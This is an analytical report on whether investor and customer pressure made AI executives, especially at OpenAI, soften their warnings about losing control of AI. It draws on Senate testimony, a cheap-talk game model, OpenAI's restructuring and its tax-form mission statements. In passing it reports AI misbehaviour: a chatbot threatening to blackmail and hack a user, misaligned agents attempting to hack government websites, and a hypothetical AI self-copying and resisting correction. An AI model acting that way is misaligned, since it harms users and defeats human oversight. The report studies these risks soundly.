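# Commercial pressure and AI executives' softer talk of losing control of AI

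## What AI executives warned of in 2023, and how money can shape such warnings

In 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies told governments and the public that the technology they were building might escape human control or cause human extinction. The best known were Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (an AI laboratory). Several of these executives later raised the danger less often or in milder words. Meanwhile, their companies sold to large businesses and raised record sums from investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in late 2026.

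The commercial explanation is that executives softened their warnings because they needed customers and capital. A competing view, nearly the opposite, is that the warnings themselves were good for business. Another, simpler possibility is that executives changed their minds as they learned more.

### Loss of control, misalignment and existential risk

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about AI systems taking over AI research, includes temporary losses as well as permanent ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, describes loss of control as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that regaining control could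 be expensive or impossible. Other definitions refer to losing oversight, or to systems that actively undermine the people in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects several of these definitions and argues that none of them first defines control.

An executive can say both "we control our product" and "we might lose control of AI" without contradiction, because the first statement is about this year's model and the second is about a later one.

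Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early version of a well-known chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Misalignment is the most discussed route to loss of control, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that there are many others.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They also distinguished two ways AI might lead to extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon, or have accidents with it. Alternatively, the AI system itself might act against human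 interests. The argument for taking this second possibility seriously runs roughly as follows. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a system to do, and almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. If such a system could also improve its own intelligence, it might quickly outstrip its makers. By the time they noticed that its goal was wrong, it would be able to resist correction.

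A warning of extinction may concern something other than loss of control. An executive who switches from talking about runaway systems to talking about AI-designed pathogens is still warning of existential risk. "Softer messaging" can therefore mean fewer mentions of loss of control, weaker wording, or a shift to more ordinary risks, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His testimony, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), was milder than its reputation. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman accepted the suggestion and talked about employment. He said he was very optimistic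 about the jobs of the future, and described GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over it.

Altman returned to the question only after another witness prompted him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, remarked that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction or say how the harm would come about.

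Altman's policy proposals were more pointed than his language. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and to say what they would do about it. Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which would be a loss of control. He told another senator that the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, and that the models available then did not need them.

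Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a stronger warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, listed the laboratory heads in its opening sentence with the prize-winning scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone worried only about terrorists with AI-designed viruses could have signed it in good conscience.

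Altman had been blunter elsewhere. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that in 2015 he told a conference AI would probably lead to the end of the world, though there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" on the podcast of StrictlyVC, a publication for venture capitalists. He made his bleakest remark of 2023 to an audience of investors, which counts against the theory that investors only want to hear good news.

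OpenAI already had commercial ties when Altman testified to Congress. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he named the bank Morgan Stanley and the payments company Stripe as customers, and described a "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment from Microsoft that supplied capital and supercomputers. He also described arrangements meant to limit that money's influence. A nonprofit controlled the business, binding commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". At the hearing he told Senator Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

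Marcus was unimpressed, and in his opening statement he gave an early version of the commercial explanation. Referring to the sums at stake, he said that "missions drift." He quoted OpenAI's founding promise to work free of any need to generate financial return, and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft.

This makes 2023 harder to use as a baseline. OpenAI was under some commercial pressure that May, and its chief executive did not bring up extinction at every opportunity. A later remark about "tools" or jobs differs from the signed statement but hardly from the Senate testimony.

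### Who is listening

When the head of an AI company says its product may one day escape control, this matters to several groups for different reasons. The entries below are inferred from each group's position, not taken from surveys.

| Audience | What the listener stands to lose | What the listener stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Confidence in a system already wired into their operations; possible liability if it misbehaves | Time to limit what the system can touch |
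| Private investors | Value, if buyers or governments take fright | A reason to believe the technology is powerful enough to justify the price |
| Public-market investors | Value again, with the share price reacting within minutes | Fair notice before they buy |
| Computing suppliers | Orders, if governments slow the training of large models | Orders, if alarm feeds a race to build bigger ones |
| Staff | Peace of mind, and the worth of their own shares | Evidence that the boss shares their worries |
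| Regulators and legislators | The option of leaving the industry alone | Grounds to act, and inside knowledge of what to act on |
| The public | Ease with a product they use every day | A chance to demand protection |

Each listener's response then affects the company through a contract signed or delayed, a researcher hired or lost, a licence requirement, or a higher or lower valuation. In several rows, a warning could either help or hurt the company. A private investor may see a frightening technology as too risky or as too important to pass up, and may lean one way when buying and the other when trying to sell.

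The rows also overlap. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computers in 2023, so a single statement from Altman reached it in both roles. The audiences also differ in whether they can speak to the company privately. A fund about to invest a billion dollars can ask the chief executive in a private meeting how worried he really is, while a pensioner buying ten shares on the stock exchange has only what the company tells everyone. A company that moves from private fundraising towards a stock market listing therefore gains listeners whom it can address only in public. Economists have a model of roughly this problem.

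### Cheap talk with two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked why people make some claims in public and others in private, and when public claims are more credible. They call talk "cheap" when listeners cannot verify it, it binds nobody, and making the claim does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. Such talk matters only through what listeners do after hearing it.

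In the model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in, but two listeners, Q and R, do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. If Q chooses the action that fits, the speaker gets v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2. If she chooses the other, he gets nothing. For R, the values are w₁ and w₂. Any of these values can be negative, which means the speaker would rather that listener have the wrong belief in that state.

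When the speaker talks to Q alone, he can be credible only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. Otherwise he has a reason to lie in one of the states, and Q, knowing this, will discount what he tells her. The same holds for R with w₁ and w₂. When both are listening, he cannot tell them different things, so his incentives add up, and he can be honest only if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both zero or more.

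Two of the possible outcomes are directly relevant to executives. In the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline, the speaker would mislead R in private, but Q is also listening and matters more to him, so R hears the truth. In the second, subversion, he would be honest with Q in private, but with R listening he would lose too much by being honest, so Q learns nothing. Their example is a firm that talks to investors while a potential competitor listens. The firm always wants to scare off the competitor. Its public statements stay informative, even to the competitor, if it cares most about raising capital. If it cares most about the competitor, investors can no longer trust what it announces.

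There is also mutual discipline, where the speaker is credible to neither listener alone but is credible to both together, because his temptations to lie point in opposite directions. A firm wants the bond-rating agency to think it rich and the union to think it poor. (The remaining cases are the simple ones, in which honesty is possible everywhere or in no public or private setting at all.)

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for an AI company. Suppose the technology really is dangerous and the chief executive knows it. A public warning gains the company 3 units of trust from safety-minded listeners, such as the researchers it hopes to hire. The warning also loses it 5x units, where x is the company's commercial exposure, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it depends on customers and investors who would be scared off. The net gain from the warning is 3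 − 5x.

| Commercial exposure (x) | Trust earned | Commercial cost | Net return on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

In the notation above, v₁ is 3 and w₁ is −5x, so a public warning benefits the executive only while exposure is below 0.6. The example also assumes that a false alarm would earn a company with a safe product no trust, so safe companies have no reason to warn. Below 0.6 there is one-sided discipline, and customers hear a public warning that the executive would not have given them in a sales meeting. Above 0.6 there is subversion. The executive would still speak frankly to safety-minded listeners in private but stops warning in public, even though his beliefs about the danger are the same in every row of the table.

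If a false alarm instead earned as much trust as a true one, because nobody could tell them apart for years, every company below 0.6 would want people to think its technology was dangerous, whatever the facts. Every company above 0.6 would want them to think it was safe. Listeners who understood this would ignore both kinds of talk, because an executive's tone would show only how exposed the company was and nothing about AI.

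Farrell and Gibbons describe a case in which silence is even more attractive. A boss has two candidates for one promotion. If he tells them who will get it, the loser quits, but if he says nothing, both may stay in the hope of getting it. An AI executive can be in the same position when safety-minded staff already assume that he is worried and customers already assume that the product is fine. In the example, saying nothing then keeps the 3 units of trust and loses nothing, so it beats a warning at any exposure above zero. An executive may therefore be vague because that is his best option.

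This model is small, but its basic effect does show up with real people. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the game in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what passes between the speaker and the first. The finer predictions depend on the set-up, and there is no general theorem that public talk is less honest than private talk. In the original model, a speaker who can be honest with each listener separately can always be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, showed that this does not always hold when there are three kinds of speaker instead of two, so information can flow in private while no public statement is credible. In *Going Public* (2026), which models a group deciding on a project, public messages can achieve everything that private ones can.

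The model also leaves out reputation, as Farrell and Gibbons note. An executive who plays down a danger that later proves real will lose credibility, and one who expects this may stay candid well past 0.6.

### Warnings as advertising

Many critics believe that customers and investors respond well to talk of losing control of AI, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. It makes their products sound powerful, helps with hiring by making the work seem important, and encourages investment by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful. It can also shape regulation in their favour by putting executives at the centre of the debate, encouraging rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and drawing attention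 away from copyright, surveillance and other present-day complaints.

The most forceful version comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. He points out that tobacco companies responded to awkward science by sowing doubt and asking for more research, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster. AI companies did something new by talking it up. He notes that some of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not observe one themselves. He also notes that by that September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

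This view changes a sign in the worked example. If warnings that frighten listeners also impress them, the return on a warning is 3 + 5x, and we would expect the companies with the most at stake commercially to give the strongest warnings.

People assert this more confidently than the evidence warrants. Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were convenient and infers that they were a strategy, but he produces no document or witness. Swoboda and colleagues looked for support for the claim about investment and found none. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not neutral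 either. Still, Altman's "lights out" remark at StrictlyVC at least shows that he did not think such words would scare off venture capitalists.

A warning could attract some investors and customers and repel others, so its effect depends as much on who hears it as on how many do. An early investor buying a small stake in a possible revolution may like to hear that the technology is dangerous, while a bank's head of compliance does not. Suppose a warning brings a net return of 3 units to a company with no exposure, and each unit of exposure adds 2 units of attraction and 5 of repulsion. At exposure x, the net return is then 3 − 3x, which stays positive until the company is completely exposed (x = 1).

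This flexibility makes it hard to explain executives' statements by their incentives, since warnings can be explained as advertising and an end to warnings as reassurance for customers. A theory that fits both outcomes after the fact doesn't explain either, so the commercial explanation can be tested only if it predicts a direction in advance. The natural prediction is that executives will soften their warnings as their companies come to depend on large business customers and public shareholders, on the assumption that both groups dislike talk of loss of control.

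### How to tell whether money did it

The most obvious check is timing. If money caused the softening, it should have come after the new dependence began, or while the company was visibly preparing for it. Altman's second appearance before the Senate shows both the appeal and the weakness of this test. In May 2023 he had asked for a licensing agency. In May 2025, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*, he and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) drew the same contrast but also pointed out that the second hearing was all about winning a global race in AI. So the subject had changed, as had the politics in Washington. Altman had also revised his view of regulation, which is different from his view of loss of control. Events unrelated to commercial pressure can affect the timing too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that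 misaligned AI agents have by now tried to hack government websites, and an executive who sounds more worried after that may just be responding to the news. Softening that began well before the commercial pressure, or that went no further when the pressure rose, would count against the commercial explanation.

A sharper comparison is between what one executive tells different audiences in the same period, when the executive's beliefs are unlikely to have changed. If the executive warns safety researchers about losing control of AI but doesn't warn bankers, the audience is the most likely reason. The topic may also explain some of the difference, since an executive asked about quarterly prices has little reason to discuss extinction. If an executive gives a customers' conference the same warning as the Senate, that is evidence against commercial influence.

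People inside the companies can sometimes report what outsiders have to guess, so their testimony can help test the model. If subversion explains the softer talk, executives should still speak frankly in private after they stop doing so in public, and colleagues, internal messages and court records should show them to be more worried than they sound. If they are as relaxed in private as on stage, a real change of mind becomes the better explanation. Witnesses who left after a quarrel have motives that may bias what they remember, and an account from someone who was present when the wording changed is worth more than a general impression of the culture.

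One way to test the commercial explanation is to see whether the companies that depend most on cautious customers also warn the least. The 2023 hearing offers a small example. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who described her employer as an enterprise technology company and not a consumer one, told the senators that AI systems "are within our control today" and that no new agency was necessary. Altman, whose business was far younger, wanted the agency. This fits the commercial explanation, but IBM was not trying to build superhuman intelligence, and people who fear superhuman intelligence are more likely than others to found a company devoted to it. The difference may therefore have existed before either firm had a customer. The commercial explanation would be harder to defend if a company that lives on sales to businesses still warned more loudly than its rivals.

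The last test uses statements that the law requires. Farrell and Gibbons mention a case that falls outside their own model, a firm choosing how to account for its inventory. The firm wants shareholders to see high profits and the tax office to see low ones, but its tax bill depends directly on the figure it reports, so the report is not cheap talk. A prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, is somewhat similar, because it must list what could harm the investment, and omitting something serious can bring lawsuits. If a company's executives had stopped mentioning loss of control in speeches but its prospectus then described the danger at length, that would suggest they still believed in the danger but had become less willing to talk about it. This evidence is limited, because lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many dangers rather than too few.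 A prospectus that matched what the executives were already saying in public would not support the commercial explanation.

The strongest evidence against the commercial explanation would combine several of these results. An executive whose company depended more than ever on business customers and outside capital would warn about loss of control more loudly than before, with those customers and investors listening and no law requiring it. Anyone who still held the commercial explanation would have to fall back on the view that such warnings serve as advertising, and then explain why the same audiences had ever made executives go quiet.

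## OpenAI's investors and its conversion to a for-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI is a good case for the timing test because it changed its terms for investors on known dates, and Altman published long essays between those changes. In 2019 the company told investors that its mission came before their returns, and by the end of 2025 they held ordinary shares. Some of what OpenAI and Altman wrote about danger also changed over these years, though not always when one would expect if commercial pressure were the cause.

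### A company that might never pay

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its application for tax-exempt status, quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI said it had no plans to develop commercial products. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, along with computing credits. But by 2019, according to OpenAI (2024), it thought it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

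In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. All investors and staff signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

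OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with warnings in large purple boxes. The best-known warning comes from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, a later form of the capped-profit company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the agreement's advice to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. heise online's *Investments are donations* pointed out that the warning was still on OpenAI's website in 2024, when reports of a restructuring were already circulating.

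Investors also read about loss of control in the 2019 announcement. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they worried about machines pursuing goals that their operators had misspecified, which describes misalignment without using the word. They added that OpenAI would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise, even if its investors then got nothing. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation still invested, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. So talk of misalignment doesn't always drive capital away. But these were a few investors willing to accept capped returns and the notice in the purple box, and OpenAI would soon need many more.

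### Investors ask for ordinary shares

OpenAI first loosened the cap on its investors' returns. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had changed its rules to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it roughly every four years.

A bigger change came with the funding round of October 2024, in which OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company whose investors could own shares with no cap on profits (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). Other reports said investors could take their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Either way, if it had not converted, OpenAI would have owed billions of dollars while it was spending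 heavily on computing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) repeats Ebrahim's terms almost word for word, so it does little to confirm them. OpenAI has not published the contracts.

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction that had been the point of the structure in 2019. The company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would swap its rights for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

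At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a larger round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, that valued the company at $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI received the rest after its conversion. Ebrahim puts the investment that SoftBank finalised two months later at $41 billion.

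This is good evidence that investors' demands changed OpenAI's legal form, since the company itself gave that reason. It is much weaker evidence about Altman's warnings, because the reported conditions concern shares, caps and deadlines, and no account of either round mentions a condition on what executives could say in public.

### What the conversion did to the cap

If V is the total value OpenAI eventually distributes and C is the most that investors and staff could receive under their caps, the old terms gave the nonprofit V − C once V exceeded C, and nothing before that. Under the terms of October 2025, the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares, so it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or when V is about 1.35 times C. Above that point, investors and staff receive more under the new terms than they would have under the old ones.

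The table uses an invented C of $1 trillion. It leaves out later share issues and some extra shares that the nonprofit can earn, so it shows only the broad pattern.

| Value to share out | Nonprofit, old terms | Investors and staff, old terms | Nonprofit, new terms | Investors and staff, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.5 trillion | $0.13 trillion | $0.37 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $1 trillion |
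| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $1 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $14.8 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is just a very successful company, but far worse, and investors far better, if AGI produces the enormous wealth that the cap was meant for. Altman used to be very concerned about this second outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the conversion, quotes him as saying in 2020 that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have it.

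In the cheap-talk model's terms, OpenAI's commercial exposure rose. The company sought new shareholders because it could not fund itself without them, and they have an uncapped stake in extremely powerful AI. These shareholders may or may not dislike hearing about loss of control, since a warning can also work as advertising.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had power over the deal, because they oversee charitable assets and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI had already made its largest concession on 5 May, when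 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025 and left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and for current and former employees. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. All shareholders now own the same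 kind of ordinary stock.

In return for not opposing the deal, the two states obtained conditions on safety:

- The Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware statement.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' finances out of it.
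- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must have no seat on the Group's board.

The day before the conversion closed, OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum recording their agreement. Attorney General Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court, after securing concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety.

Critics remained wary. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the original proposal and listed five signs that would show, over the following year, whether OpenAI was serious about its charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the agreement had many gaps. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He has a point,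 although the nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

The Foundation holds only 26% of the Group's shares, but it still controls the Group because it alone appoints the directors. Ebrahim's objection that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control confuses ownership with control. His complaint about the people involved is harder to answer. At the closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the Group's board, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The Foundation's board has since gained Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, whom a company trying to ignore misalignment would be unlikely to appoint.

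The conditions matter to the commercial explanation because they are enforceable. An attorney general can take OpenAI to court for breaking them, which nobody could do over a pessimistic essay. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits and accepted a duty to ignore those profits when judging safety. It would be surprising for investors to accept such legal terms about danger if they had wanted all talk of it gone.

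### Altman's essays and the funding dates

Altman published several long essays on the future of AI during these years. The table lists three of them alongside the events above and the Microsoft investment he described to the Senate in 2023.

| Date | Money and legal form | Altman's essay | On losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI LP, with capped returns | | |
| January 2023 | Multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft | | |
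| 24 February 2023 | | "Planning for AGI and beyond" | A misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm" to the world |
| 23 September 2024 | | "The Intelligence Age" | No mention |
| 2 October 2024 | $6.6 billion round, with a conversion expected | | |
| 27 December 2024 | Plan for ordinary shares and no nonprofit control | | |
| 31 March 2025 | SoftBank-led round, partly conditional on restructuring | | |
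| 5 May 2025 | Decision to keep nonprofit control | | |
| 10 June 2025 | | "The Gentle Singularity" | Alignment is the first problem to solve; no mention of catastrophe |
| 28 October 2025 | Recapitalisation | | |
| December 2025 | SoftBank completes its investment | | |

In "Planning for AGI and beyond," Altman wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks of AGI were existential, though some people in the field thought them fictitious. He also presented the company's structure as a safeguard. He said the cap on shareholders' returns kept OpenAI from trying to capture value without limit, and that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

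In "The Intelligence Age", Altman predicted that superintelligence might arrive within a few thousand days and would bring enormous prosperity. He acknowledged high-stakes challenges and said the story would not be entirely positive. He specifically named upheaval in the labour market and a shortage of computing power, which might limit AI to the rich and make it a cause of wars. He did not mention misalignment or any system that people cannot stop. By the definitions used here, this is softer messaging in two senses, because Altman left out loss of control and put more ordinary risks in its place.

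The $6.6 billion round closed nine days later. The chief executive had written an essay about prosperity that left out the risk of losing control of the technology while he was raising that money. The timing fits the commercial explanation, and it looks damning to anyone who already suspects a commercial motive.

But nine days was rather late to start persuading investors, who had been negotiating for weeks and could have asked him about the risk in private. If the essay was for investors at all, it was more likely for those OpenAI would need in the next round.

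Altman also had a technical reason to be optimistic that month. OpenAI had just released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that it later described as a new research paradigm. Meanwhile, California's governor was considering SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI, which he vetoed six days after the essay appeared. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. An essay on the danger of runaway AI would have been awkward for that campaign, whatever investors thought. Avoiding regulation and reassuring investors are separate commercial interests, and the essay's date doesn't show which of them, if either, influenced it.

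The other two essays fit the pattern less well. Altman wrote the most alarming of the three a month after Microsoft's investment, when OpenAI already depended on a single large investor for money and computers. When he wrote "The Gentle Singularity," billions of dollars from SoftBank still depended on the restructuring, so the financial pressure was at least as great as in September 2024. Yet he returned to alignment, proposing that the world first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His wording was mild, and his example of misaligned AI was social media feeds that keep people scrolling. This was a weaker warning than "grievous harm," but "The Intelligence Age" had not warned about misalignment at all.

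Three essays, picked from several, are weak evidence of a trend. If Altman's tone had varied at random, the bluntest of the three would have been the earliest one time in three. A steady decline in bluntness would have been somewhat stronger evidence, since it would occur by chance one time in six, but the essays do not show one.

Altman was also less reassuring in conversation than in his essays. On a podcast in 2025, according to Platformer, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined its scientists asking what they had done. That year, OpenAI was settling its new terms with investors and two attorneys general. Altman left open whether the answer would be good or bad and didn't say that AI might escape control, so the remark is closer to unease than to a warning. Still, it suggests that his essays don't include everything he was willing to say.

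OpenAI's three announcements about its own structure allow a fairer comparison, because each explained the company's finances to much the same readers. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever named machines with misspecified goals as a danger. The December 2024 announcement mentions safety several times but does not mention any way AI might go wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), promised "safe and aligned systems" in *Built to benefit everyone*. He said that the Foundation would spend part of an initial $25 billion on "AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet, but he did not mention loss of control.

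OpenAI's announcements support the commercial explanation better than the essays do. The two later ones use weaker wording, and both concern a structure that OpenAI said it needed to raise capital. Here too, though, different people wrote the earlier and later texts. Sutskever, who was among the OpenAI founders most worried about superintelligence, left in May 2024. His departure could account for much of the change in tone even if no investor asked for it, though that leaves open why he left.

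### "Safely" and the tax forms

American nonprofits must briefly describe their mission on their annual tax return, Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for every year from 2016 to 2024. He points out that they have some legal weight, since the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose.

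The table combines his comparison with the forms for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Tax year | Core of the mission or goal | "Safely" | "Safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
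| 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No | No | No |

Press accounts disagree about whether earlier filings used the word "safely". Gioino writes that it was in every previous filing, but it does not appear in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, where OpenAI instead states a wish to help the world build "safe AI technology". "Safely" first appears in the form for 2022, which was due in November 2023 after an extension. Altman signed the extinction statement that same year. The word lasted for two filings, whereas the promise about financial return lasted for eight, so removing the promise was the sharper break with the past.

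Altman signed the form for 2023 on 13 November 2024, and it contains both phrases. He signed the form for 2024 on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalisation. In that form, the mission is shortened to one sentence that contains neither phrase.

Ebrahim, who brought the change to wide attention, sees it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. He also worries that the board will be harder to hold accountable for neglecting safety if the company's mission does not mention it. He discusses the deletion alongside lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death, and Platformer's report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

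A good reply to this is that the new sentence is older than the one it replaced. It matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and the company opened its 2019 announcement with the same words. OpenAI therefore had different missions on its website and its tax return for years, until it changed the return to match in 2025. It also had to drop "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" eventually, because the phrase would have been an odd description of a group in which investors and staff held nearly three-quarters of the ordinary shares.

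The match is incomplete, though. In 2019 the sentence also said that OpenAI would pursue its mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and the Charter likewise commits the company to building safe AGI. OpenAI kept the general aim on its tax form but left out the part about building safe AGI. The conversion didn't require this omission, since a public benefit corporation can include safety in its mission.

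The dates suggest that the legal conversion prompted the new sentence, rather than a demand from investors about wording. If the October 2024 investors had objected to "safely", Altman probably would not have signed a form containing the word six weeks after they paid. Commercial pressure still played a part, because OpenAI converted to raise money, but it operated through lawyers and corporate paperwork rather than through an executive choosing milder words to avoid frightening a customer.

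In the description of its work elsewhere on the 2024 form, OpenAI still used the supposedly abandoned phrase, referring to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when explaining why it had set up the Safety and Security Committee. The same passage lists grants for alignment research, which the previous year's form did not. OpenAI was therefore presumably not trying to hide its interest in safety from the tax authority.

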